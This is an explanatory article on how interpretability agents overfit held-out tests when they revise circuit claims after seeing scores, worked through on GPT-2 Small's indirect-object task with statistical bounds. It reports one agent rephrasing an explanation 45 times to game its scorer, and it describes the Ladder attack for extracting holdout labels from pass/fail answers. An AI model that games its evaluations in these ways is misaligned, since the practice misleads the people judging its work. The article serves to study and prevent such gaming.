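# How automated interpretability agents overfit held-out tests, and how to prevent it

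## Circuit claims, held-out interventions and the agents that test them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. They typically produce circuit claims, which are testable statements that a named subset of the network's components and connections, the circuit, produces a particular behaviour. They have done most of this work by hand, but now delegate some of it to interpretability agents, which are language-model systems that form circuit claims, run experiments on the network and revise the claims based on the results.

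A claim can look good by luck, so careful experimenters test it on held-out data, which played no part in forming it. If an agent sees the test results and revises its claim in response, its later claims may fit accidents of the test data rather than the mechanism in the network. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even when the agent does not intend to cheat.

### The indirect object task in GPT-2 Small

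Much of the research on circuits uses one small language model, GPT-2 Small, and one small task. The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. An attention head carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, and the text determines which positions it reads from. Each layer also has an MLP, which processes each position separately.

The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. "John", the subject, is wrong, and the clue is that his name has already appeared twice. The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

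A language model assigns every possible next word a raw score called a logit. The usual measure of IOI behaviour is the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. It is positive when the right name has the higher logit. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

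They then proposed a circuit of 26 heads that performs most of this computation in roughly three steps. Some early heads detect that a name has occurred before. A second group, active at the end of the sentence, steers attention away from the repeated name. A third group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name into the prediction. The circuit also includes two heads that push against the right answer and eight "backup" heads that do little until an experimenter disables the name movers, and then take over the copying.

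Researchers usually define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's graph. The nodes are components, here heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one node to another when the second reads the output of the first. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) that one can't run a subgraph on its own, because a head inside the circuit still takes input from heads outside it. The experimenter has to decide what to supply in place of that input.

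### Ablation, patching and the recovery score

An intervention deliberately changes the network's internal activations, the numbers its components output while processing a prompt, so that the experimenter can see how the final output changes. The crudest kind, zero ablation, sets a component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. Their reference sentences kept the grammar of the IOI templates but used three unrelated names, so the average preserved the information that a name appeared in a given position, but not which name it was. When they mean-ablated the heads outside their circuit, the model kept 87% of its original logit difference.

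Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input, and the choice of that input determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from a prompt about the Louvre shows which components handle the landmark, while using the same sentence in Italian shows which ones handle the language.

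A patching test needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupt IOI prompts by replacing the second mention of the subject with the indirect object. The example sentence becomes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the correct answer changes from Mary to John. Both versions are ordinary IOI sentences. They prefer this method to the older practice of adding random noise to the input because they found signs that noise pushes the model into states it does not normally enter and so breaks the mechanism under study.

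The experimenter then runs the network three times:

1. on the clean prompt, saving the activations of the claimed components;
2. on the corrupted prompt, recording the output;
3. on the corrupted prompt again, overwriting the claimed components' activations with the saved clean ones.

Each run gives a logit difference, always computed as Mary minus John. The recovery score compares them:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), clipped to the range 0 to 1

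Suppose the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 2.8. The corruption moved the output by 7.0 and the patch brought back 6.3 of that, so recovery is 0.90. A score of 0 means the patch restored none of the clean behaviour, and 1 means it restored all of it. Zhang and Nanda normalise their logit differences in the same way, and their results typically fall between 0 and 1. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adds clipping, which forces every score into that range. Clipped scores don't distinguish a patch that makes matters worse from one that does nothing, but because they are bounded, simple statistical guarantees exist for their average.

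Recovery and Wang and colleagues' 87% are both shares of the original behaviour, but they measure different things. The 87% is the share that remains when the experimenter disables the heads outside the circuit. Recovery is the share that returns when the experimenter restores only the claimed components in an otherwise corrupted run. It tests sufficiency, and the test is fairly easy to pass because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a late component's activation in a clean run depends on the clean activations before it. Patching in that activation therefore also restores the results of upstream work that the claim may leave out. The IOI scores fit this explanation. Asiaee measured mean recovery for five IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads and got values between 0.959 and 0.972, with the three-head circuit, which contained only name movers, at 0.964. A high score is therefore evidence that the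 named heads can carry the behaviour, but only weak evidence that they are the whole mechanism or that the network needs them.

### Why the test uses other data

There are 487,344 ways to choose three attention heads out of 144. If a researcher or agent scores a large fraction of those sets on 20 prompts, the best-scoring set will be partly better than the others and partly just suited to the particular names and verbs in those prompts. Its score will therefore tend to overestimate how well it does on other prompts, and the size of the overestimate can't be worked out from the score alone.

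The same problem occurs in ordinary statistics. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes an analyst who picks promising variables from a dataset, fits a model to them on the same data and reports a textbook significance test. The test doesn't account for the other analyses the analyst could have run, so the reported significance level is wrong.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes machine learning's standard remedy as a single trick, which is to divide the data into a training set, which researchers can use however they like, and a test set, which decides the ranking. Many projects add a third part, the validation set, for choosing among versions of a method and tuning its settings. Researchers are expected to check the validation set repeatedly, and this doesn't harm the final result as long as nobody reports the validation score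 as that result.

Interpretability researchers have adopted this scheme. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides a training split for discovering circuits, a validation split for tuning, a public test set for quick iteration and a private test set that users never see. Users submit their circuits and the benchmark's operators score them.

A circuit test consists of a prompt pair and an intervention, so the experimenter must specify how both are chosen, not just how the sentences are divided. The intervention distribution is the stated rule for drawing test interventions, and it determines which population of tests a score describes. The discovery data are the prompts and interventions that the agent may use freely while it forms its claim. The holdout is the set the experimenter reserves for judging that claim.

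Heimersheim and Nanda similarly distinguish two kinds of patching experiment. In exploratory work, a researcher typically patches one component at a time across the model to look for hints. In confirmatory work, the researcher patches many components at once to check a circuit already proposed. They advise using narrow variations between prompts for exploring, and for confirming, a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to respond to. Their distinction concerns what each experiment can show. It doesn't require separate data for the two stages, so a researcher can run an otherwise sound confirmatory experiment on the same prompts that suggested the circuit.

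### What an interpretability agent does

An agent works in a loop. It observes how a component behaves, proposes an explanation, tests it with an intervention, and keeps or revises the explanation according to the result. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. For each component, the agent starts with 20 task prompts and some precomputed measurements. In each cycle it reads the previous results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests new experiments, giving a reason for each. Separate software runs the experiments and returns the output. The tools include activation patching, a display of which words a head attends to, and a method for reading off what the network would predict at an intermediate layer.

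The agent can also write its own prompts. To test whether one head responded only to acts of giving, it tried a sentence in which one person talks to another in a park. On average, it took 4.5 cycles and 14.2 tool calls per component before settling on a final description.

Other systems follow much the same pattern. HYVE, the agent presented in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), returns refuted hypotheses to the next round as context. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) proposes competing hypotheses and tests them repeatedly with targeted prompts.

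Haklay's and Khan's systems explain what the parts of a circuit do after someone has located it. Locating the circuit no longer requires specialised software. According to the speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, a user can tell a general coding agent such as Claude Code to find a particular circuit in a particular model, and it will do so.

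These agents are useful because they can revise their circuit claims after a failed experiment. They may do so any number of times on discovery data.

### One claim, one thousand prompt pairs

Suppose an interpretability agent studies GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. After some cycles on its discovery data, it claims that a particular set of attention heads produces the behaviour. An evaluator, a person or program, has a holdout of 1,000 prompt pairs drawn independently from the IOI templates. Each pair has a clean prompt and a corrupted one in which the second mention of the subject is swapped. For each pair, the evaluator patches the claimed heads' activations from the clean run into the corrupted run and computes recovery. The evaluator accepts the claim if mean recovery is at least 0.90.

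The example is convenient because the task is simple and its numbers are well known, but their being well known also makes it a little artificial. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads of the published IOI circuit from memory, including each head's layer and index. The example assumes an agent that works from its experiments instead.

The evaluator wants to know about more than these 1,000 pairs. The quantity of interest is the population mean, the average recovery over all the pairs that the templates could produce, and the holdout gives only an estimate of it. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that their mean misses the population mean by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting that probability to 5% and solving for ε gives the half-width of a 95% confidence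 interval:

ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) ) = √( 3.689 / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.043

If the evaluator repeatedly drew a fresh holdout of 1,000 pairs and scored the same claim on each, the measured mean would land within 0.043 of the population mean at least 95% of the time. A measured mean of 0.95 thus gives an interval from about 0.907 to 0.993. A measured mean of 0.91 also passes the test, but its interval reaches down to 0.867, so acceptance at 0.90 does not establish a population mean of 0.90. The test rarely accepts claims that fall well short of the threshold. A claim with a population mean of 0.85 would pass only if its measured mean were at least 0.05 too high, and by the one-sided form of the inequality, the probability of that is at most exp(−5), or about 0.7%.

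The interval is wide because it has to hold for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. If the scores' standard deviation were 0.1, the usual interval based on the normal curve would have a half-width of about 0.006. Halving the Hoeffding half-width takes four times as many pairs, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 18,400. Asiaee's five IOI circuits differ in mean recovery by at most 0.013, so separate Hoeffding intervals from 1,000 pairs each could not rank them, although a direct comparison on the same pairs might.

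Hoeffding's inequality treats the claim as fixed and the 1,000 pairs as random, so the claim must be settled without any knowledge of the holdout. The evaluator must also choose the number of pairs beforehand. Asiaee warns that the formula does not justify checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look favourable.

Suppose the agent's first claim scores 0.88 and the evaluator reports that score to the agent. The agent drops one head, adds another and submits the new set, which scores 0.91 on the same 1,000 pairs. The half-width of 0.043 is valid for the first score but not for the second, because the second claim depends on which pairs were drawn. With another draw, the first claim might have scored 0.90, and the agent would have had no reason to change it. The new score may still be close to the population mean, but the inequality no longer limits the difference between them.

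## How feedback from a held-out test leads to overfitting

Revising a claim after seeing its holdout score may barely affect the reliability of the next score, or it may make that score worthless. To work out which, it helps to define a query as one submission of a claim to the holdout and the answer returned, and the transcript as the full record of answers the agent has received.

### Test results inside the agent's loop

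HYVE, the agent that Khan and colleagues built, works on one component of a circuit at a time. It writes a plan and code to test each hypothesis, and moves on once a result supports one. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HYVE returns to the hypothesis stage, for up to three rounds per component. If all three hypotheses fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, which later stages use to label the component and summarise the circuit.

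Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 small transformers with 163 components whose roles they already knew. They compiled each transformer's weights from a short program for a task such as counting or sorting, then trained it further to make the weights more like an ordinary network's while preserving the circuit. HYVE had to give each component one of five role labels, describe what it did, and work out what task the whole circuit performed. Two language models graded the free-text answers, and the lower grade counted. The researchers also tested a version without validation, in which the first hypothesis went straight into the final answer. All scores run from 0 to 1.

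| Model running HYVE | Role labels | Descriptions | Task identified | Task identified, no validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Without validation, the first three models also scored 4 to 7 points lower on role labels, while Qwen scored a point higher. The validation loop never used the answer key, so HYVE could not have fitted its explanations to the key. Feedback from experiments seems to make explanations more accurate, at least for the stronger models, and an evaluator who withheld all of it would lose that benefit.

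HYVE has no separate holdout. It designs every test and sees every result, so its loop has the structure that produces adaptive overfitting, but overfitting has not been measured in it. Its tests also vary in how thoroughly they test a hypothesis. Human raters scored the validation plans for 17 components on a scale from 0 to 2, and the averages ranged from 0.71 for Qwen to 1.71 for GPT-5.4. In one run, the hypothesis was that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier words, but the plan never tested whether it combined that information, so the hypothesis could pass while being partly wrong.

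Some agents get numerical scores instead of a verdict. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent explains features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers extract from a network and try to match to concepts. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It then scores the hypothesis on seven metrics and writes revisions aimed at the weakest ones. To measure the benefit of refinement, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used the same seven metrics to rank a one-shot explanation against the refined ones from up to four rounds. A refined explanation came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

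Those percentages partly reflect the number of candidates, because up to four refined explanations compete with a single baseline. If five candidates were ranked at random, a refined one would come first 80% of the time. With Claude, each of the five candidates came first for between 17% and 23% of the 60 features, close to the 20% expected by chance. Some explanations clearly improved. One changed from "knowledge and understanding expressions" about technology to informal French phrasing, which was what actually activated the feature. But the win rates alone can't separate improvement from the advantage of having more candidates. Comparing the baseline with one refined explanation, chosen beforehand, on new prompts could separate the two.

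Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their feature-explaining agent a scoring tool that it could call during its investigation. In one run, the agent tested four theories and then rephrased its explanation 45 times without running another experiment, trying to raise its score by 2%. They reported that every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the scorer. For one feature, the automated explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% at predicting which sentences activated the feature, while a human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%.

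Gaming a scorer is different from overfitting a holdout. If the scoring method favours short, blunt explanations, it will favour them on new sentences too, so a fresh holdout won't reveal the problem. A fresh holdout does reveal overfitting, because an advantage that depends on the particular sentences in one holdout disappears on the next. A run of 45 rephrasings could easily produce both problems.

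Haklay and colleagues logged 6,382 tool calls by their agent over three runs on each of six tasks. The agent averaged 4.5 cycles and 14.2 calls per component, so one pass over the 18 heads in their version of the GPT-2 Small IOI circuit would take about 80 cycles and 256 calls. These calls were exploratory experiments, not holdout queries, but an agent that consulted a holdout once per cycle would make about 80 queries while studying a single circuit. The 100 queries used in the calculations below are therefore a realistic number.

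### Repeated tries

Suppose a test wrongly passes a false claim 5% of the time. If an agent submits three false claims, each to a separate, independent test, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With 14 false claims, the probability exceeds one half.

This error is the same whether the three claims are unrelated or the agent rewrites its claim after each failure and tests it on fresh data. The remedy is to make each test stricter. If each of the three tests has a false-pass rate of 1.7%, the chance of at least one false pass stays at about 5%.

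HYVE runs at most three rounds, so the agent gets few tries. But the agent writes a new test for each hypothesis, so nobody knows the false-pass rate of the individual tests. The 14% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for HYVE.

### Picking the best of many

Now suppose the agent prepares 100 circuits in advance, submits them all, and reports the one with the highest score. Every circuit has a population mean recovery of 0.88, just below the evaluator's threshold of 0.90, so none should pass. Recovery varies across prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2. For simplicity, we assume the circuits' scores are independent and roughly normal.

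On 1,000 prompt pairs, each circuit's measured mean has a standard error of 0.2/√1,000, or 0.0063. The highest of 100 independent normal draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the best circuit should score about

0.88 + 2.5 × 0.0063 ≈ 0.896

and fail. The probability that any of the 100 reaches 0.90 is about 7.5%. On 50 prompt pairs the standard error is 0.028, and the best circuit should score about 0.95. It passes comfortably, as do roughly 24 of the others, and there is nothing special about any of them.

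In practice the agent would score all its circuits on the same pairs, and chance would affect the scores of circuits that share heads in similar ways. The best circuit's score would then be inflated by less than these figures. But the calculation shows why small holdouts can mislead even when no agent revises anything. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that correcting for testing many hypotheses is easy if the whole set is known and doesn't depend on the holdout. Here the evaluator knows there were 100 circuits and can widen the interval to match.

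### Revising a claim in response to scores

Adaptive revision can do more harm than picking the best-scoring candidate, because the agent can combine small chance gains from many answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. An analyst has n samples, each with d measured attributes. Every attribute is pure noise, with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst asks for each attribute's average in the sample and notes its sign. The analyst then builds an index by adding the attributes with positive averages, subtracting those with negative ones, and dividing by √d so that the index also has a standard deviation of 1.

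The true average of this index is 0, as it is for each attribute in it, but its expected average in the sample is √(2d/(πn)). With 100 attributes and 1,000 samples, that is 0.25. Picking the single most extreme attribute would give only about 0.09. The index gives a higher average because each attribute's sample average is slightly above or below 0 by chance, and the analyst now knows the direction for all 100.

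The analyst could have written down the first 100 queries in advance, and only the last one depends on earlier answers. Correcting for 101 queries would still be far too weak, because the last query could have been any of 2¹⁰⁰ different indexes, one for each pattern of signs.

### Counting the claims an agent could reach

The same reasoning gives a general bound on the error. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any claim fixed before the holdout is drawn. An agent's later claims aren't fixed by then, but the list of claims it could submit is.

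Take an agent that receives only pass or fail. Fix its discovery data, its instructions and the random numbers it uses when generating text. Its first claim is now determined. Its second claim can depend on the holdout only through the first answer, so there are at most two possible second claims. There are at most four possible third claims, and so on. Over 100 rounds the total is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹ = 2¹⁰⁰ − 1

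Nobody could write out this list, but it exists before the evaluator draws a single prompt pair. For each claim on it, Hoeffding's inequality caps the probability of an error larger than ε at 2·exp(−2nε²). If the list has M claims, the probability that at least one of them misses by that much is at most M times as large. Setting this total to δ and solving for ε gives the half-width:

ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

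With probability at least 1 − δ, every claim on the list has a held-out score within ε of its population mean. The bound therefore holds for the claim the agent ends up with, however it uses the transcript to choose from the list.

Dwork and colleagues used this argument in their paper on holdout reuse, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applied it to machine learning research agents. The random numbers don't invalidate the argument, because they are independent of the holdout and the argument holds whatever values they take.

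The table gives the half-width for a holdout of 1,000 prompt pairs and δ = 0.05.

| What the agent does | Possible claims (M) | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Submits one fixed claim | 1 | 0.043 |
| Gets pass/fail for up to 3 rounds, stops at the first pass | 3 | 0.049 |
| Sees one score to two decimals, revises once | 102 | 0.064 |
| Submits 100 claims fixed in advance | 100 | 0.064 |
| Gets pass/fail for up to 100 rounds, stops at the first pass | 100 | 0.064 |
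| Gets pass/fail for 100 rounds, continues after passes | 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 | 0.19 |
| Sees scores to two decimals for 100 rounds | about 10¹⁹⁸ | 0.48 |

The third row covers the agent whose first claim scored 0.88 and whose revision scored 0.91. A score to two decimals can take 101 values, so the agent could have made at most 101 different revisions in response. The interval around 0.91 therefore runs from about 0.846 to 0.974. That is wider than the interval for a fixed claim, but still informative because the agent saw only one score before revising.

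Testing 100 claims fixed in advance increases the interval's half-width only from 0.043 to 0.064, because the half-width depends on the logarithm of M, the number of claims the interval must cover. With 100 rounds of pass/fail feedback, M doubles every round, so its logarithm grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the half-width reaches 0.19. A measured recovery of 0.90 is then compatible with a population mean of 0.71. To get back to a half-width of 0.043, the evaluator would need about 2,250 prompt pairs for the fixed claims and about 19,800 for the pass/fail feedback.

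These half-widths are upper limits. An agent that makes sensible changes and ignores most of the feedback may have a true error far below 0.19, but the bound is the same for that agent as for one that exploits every answer.

#### Why stopping at the first pass helps so much

Suppose the evaluator answers only pass or fail, and closes the holdout as soon as a claim passes. Then whenever the agent writes a new claim, all its earlier claims must have failed, so there is only one possible transcript at each round. The tenth claim, for example, is whatever the agent writes after nine fails.

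Running the agent for 100 rounds with a dummy evaluator that always returns "fail" would produce the whole list of 100 claims in advance, so none of them depends on the holdout. The holdout determines only where on the list the process stops. An ordinary correction for 100 tests is therefore enough, even though the agent revised its claim up to 99 times.

The evaluator can also use the half-width of 0.064 to set the pass mark. A claim that passes at 0.90 could have a population mean as low as 0.836. To support the statement that population recovery is at least 0.90, the evaluator needs a pass mark of about 0.965 or a larger holdout.

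The argument fails if the evaluator reveals anything besides the verdict. If the agent also learns its score, or which prompts it failed on, there are many possible transcripts at each round. The argument also fails if the agent can continue after passing, for example to look for a smaller circuit that also passes. However, the evaluator can let the agent continue until its second pass before closing the holdout. There are then 5,050 possible claims over 100 rounds, and the half-width is 0.078.

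A transcript that consists mostly of the same answer has a short description, because it only has to list where the exceptions fall. Dwork and colleagues based one of their methods for reusing a holdout on this fact. Bertran and colleagues count transcripts in the same way for agents that learn only whether each new model beat the previous best. With 50 queries and 5,000 validation examples, the half-width in their setting grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh, when there are about 14 million possible transcripts.

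### What a hostile agent could do

One might suspect that the 2¹⁰⁰ in the bound is an accounting artefact that no real sequence of queries would exploit. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack which shows that it isn't. Their setting is a machine learning competition in which the organiser holds a secret list of n labels, each 0 or 1, and scores every submission by how many labels it gets right. The attacker knows nothing about the task and proceeds as follows:

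1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, take the majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

A random list that scores above 50% is very weak evidence about each secret label, and the vote adds up the evidence from all the kept lists. Blum and Hardt proved that the final submission scores above 50% on the test by at least an amount proportional to √(k/n). Its true accuracy is still 50%, because it contains no information about any item outside the secret list.

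With 1,000 labels and 100 random submissions, a normal approximation gives the combined list a score of about 57%, compared with about 54% for the best single submission. With 1,000 submissions, the combined list scores about 71% and the best single submission about 55%. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final submission's public score was strongly biased, and the submission did no better than guessing on the other 8,000 labels.

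The attack requires only knowing whether each submission scored at least 50%, so pass/fail feedback is not safe in itself. Moderate rounding does not help either, because the attack still works when reported scores are off by up to 1/√n, which is about 0.03 for n = 1,000 labels. A pass mark of 0.90 gives somewhat better protection if most claims score well above or below it, because most pass/fail results are then predictable and reveal little.

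Reused holdouts often cause less overfitting than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason is that people don't usually submit random guesses and pool them. An analyst who uses the holdout only to check whether the latest attempt scores well above the previous best learns little from each query. Blum and Hardt based a scoring rule called the Ladder on this habit.

An evaluator could also disguise the answers, for example by adding random noise, which works up to a point. In their paper on statistical validity, Dwork and colleagues showed that exact averages can fail after a number of adaptive queries roughly proportional to n, while adding independent noise to each answer keeps about n² answers accurate. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no computationally efficient method can stay accurate for more than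 about n³ adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered that limit to the order of n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, so adding noise is already close to the best an efficient method can do.

In both proofs, the analyst knows the distribution but not which samples the evaluator holds, and works that out from the evaluator's answers. The technique comes from tracing pirated films. A distributor puts a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy, so that the marks in a pirated version reveal whose copies were used to make it. In the proofs, the samples correspond to the customers and the evaluator's answers to the pirated film. Hardt and Ullman's analyst makes about n² queries to identify one sample, leaves that sample out of later queries, and repeats the process. Once only a few samples remain unidentified, the evaluator is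 in effect using a tiny holdout, and the analyst can easily find a query that it answers wrongly. Steinke and Ullman reduced the number of queries by a factor of n by using a code that identifies the samples one after another in a single continuing exchange.

The proofs assume that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as does most of modern cryptography. They also require data with so many attributes that a sample can cover only a small fraction of the possible cases. For a holdout of 1,000 pairs, n² is a million queries, before any constant factors. An interpretability agent that makes 80 or 100 queries makes far fewer than that, and it isn't trying to reconstruct the holdout. The results rule out any efficient method of answering queries that would make unlimited use of one holdout safe against every possible agent. If the agent had to fix all its queries in advance,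 the number of accurate answers a holdout could provide would grow exponentially with n.

### How much a circuit claim can memorise

In the competition attack, a submission is a list with one entry per test item. The attacker can memorise the labels because changing one entry doesn't affect the rest. A circuit claim is much less flexible because it specifies a single set of heads, which the evaluator patches on every prompt pair. If the agent adds a head because it helps on a few pairs, the evaluator also patches that head on all the others, whether or not it helps there.

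The counting bound shows how much this restriction helps. For the 487,344 possible three-head circuits in GPT-2 Small, the formula gives a half-width of 0.09 on 1,000 pairs. The bound covers every claim the agent could make, so it holds however many queries the agent makes, even if it can read the whole holdout. The half-width is 0.19 for circuits of exactly 26 heads, the size of the published IOI circuit, and 0.23 for arbitrary sets of heads. If claims also name connections between components, there are many more possible claims, so the bounds are wider.

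False passes can still easily happen between 0.09 and 0.23. Suppose a circuit has a population mean of 0.88, and switching any one head in or out changes its recovery on each pair by a random amount, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. Suppose also that these changes add up. The agent tries switching each of the 144 heads in turn and keeps the change if the holdout score rises. About half the switches will help by luck. Each improves the score by only about 0.0005 on average, but together they should raise it from 0.88 to about 0.916, so the circuit passes even though its population mean is still 0.88.

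This is a natural way to tidy up a circuit and involves no intent to cheat. The effect depends on the agent seeing very small differences, either from scores given to about four decimals or from being told whether the score rose. If scores were rounded to two decimals, most of the switches would appear to do nothing.

An agent can overfit more easily when its claim can include exceptions and conditions than when it must name a single circuit. Suppose two circuits both have a population mean of 0.88 on every kind of prompt, and their recoveries vary independently from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent divides the 1,000 pairs into 20 groups of 50, assigns each group whichever circuit scored better on it, and claims that the model uses one circuit for some combinations of names and objects and the other circuit for the rest. This combined claim should score about 0.896,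 which narrowly fails. With 200 groups of five, it should score about 0.93. On new prompts the score would fall back to 0.88, because the assignments reflected only which circuit had scored better by chance on each group.

With 200 groups, the claim contains 200 free choices, so there are 2²⁰⁰ possible claims and the bound is 0.27. The number of possible claims grows further if the agent can also choose how to divide the prompts or use more than two circuits. If the claim has a separate condition for each prompt pair, it is a list with an entry for every test item, like a competition submission.

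An agent could arrive at such a claim through small steps that each seem reasonable. When its circuit fails on a few pairs, the agent adds that another head takes over when the object is a drink, and later that a different head matters when the two names are similar. Either exception might be real, since networks do contain backup heads and special cases. But if the agent found the exceptions by looking at holdout failures, it can no longer use that holdout to test whether they are real.

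Free-text claims are the hardest to limit this way. Bertran and colleagues give a version of the bound for messages of limited length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write), the bound for a 32-token claim has a half-width of 0.42 on 1,000 pairs. They note that this is far too pessimistic because an agent chooses from a much smaller set of plausible phrases, but nobody yet has a good way to measure that set. An evaluator can get a much tighter bound by specifying the form of the claim before the agent starts, for instance by requiring a fixed number of heads and allowing no exceptions for particular prompts.

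## What a circuit holdout has to hold out

A holdout of 1,000 fresh prompt pairs shows whether a circuit claim depends on the particular names, places and objects in the agent's discovery data. But a recovery score also depends on the evaluator's choice of sentence templates, rule for corrupting the prompts, intervention, formula for turning logits into a score, and network. An agent can overfit its claim to any of these, and varying one in the holdout doesn't reveal overfitting to the others.

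Asiaee writes an evaluation score as an average over two things that the evaluator samples:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here X is an input (such as a prompt pair), I is an intervention, and Y is the resulting score. In the running example, only X varies, while the intervention, formula and network stay the same.

Suppose the agent finds a circuit that works only when the corrupted prompt swaps one name for the other. It will score well on any number of new pairs, because they all use that kind of corruption. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, since the population mean really is high, but that mean doesn't show how well the circuit works on IOI in general.

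Even a model's measured accuracy on the task depends on these choices. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small gets 79.7% of IOI prompts right, while Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. The two presumably differ in both the prompts they used and what they counted as a right answer.

### Where new prompts cost almost nothing

With 100 names, ten places and ten objects, a single indirect object identification (IOI) template yields 100 × 99 × 10 × 10 = 990,000 sentences. The evaluator can therefore score every submission on new pairs, so the agent never learns anything about the pairs used to test its next claim.

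Using 1,000 new pairs in each round removes most of the problem of adaptive feedback. The half-width for 100 rounds of two-decimal scores falls from 0.48 to 0.064, the same as for 100 claims fixed in advance. The 100 rounds require 100,000 pairs and 300,000 runs of a small network.

Researchers don't always evaluate on newly generated examples. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) describes a GPT-2 Small experiment with 576 candidate combinations of head and word position. The experiment used the same 64 IOI pairs for fitting and evaluation, although the generator could have produced another 64 from a new random seed.

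New test examples are harder to produce for natural tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits for six tasks, two of which consist of questions from ARC, a reasoning benchmark. They used 1,000 examples per task to find circuits and 200 others to test them. An evaluator can't generate more ARC questions by changing a random seed, and each question also needs a corrupted partner, usually with the same number of tokens so that the activations line up. For *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) left out three datasets that an earlier study had used, because they had too few examples for drawing repeated samples of 1,000 prompts. An evaluator with so little data has to reuse a holdout or ration it.

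### Templates

Testing a claim on new names doesn't show whether it holds beyond one template's wording. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Pythia, another language model. One IOI template produces sentences such as "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station, Jack gave a stack to". Here "to" appears twice, and the circuit for this template contains an extra path that starts from the repeated "to". A similar template about working at a store has only one "to", and its circuit lacks the path. An agent that had only seen sentences about commuting could describe the path as part of how Pythia identifies indirect objects in general.

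Wu and colleagues looked for such differences more broadly. They wrote 1,000 prompts for one task from several templates, found a separate circuit for each prompt, and measured how many connections the circuits shared. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits for IOI also depended on the template. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can list every template.

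Overlap is a weak guide to what circuits can do, though. Li and Subramani ran two discovery methods on the same tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of the components that appeared in either, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. So two circuits with few parts in common may both work on the same prompts. This result doesn't explain Wu and colleagues' two groups, because they used a single method.

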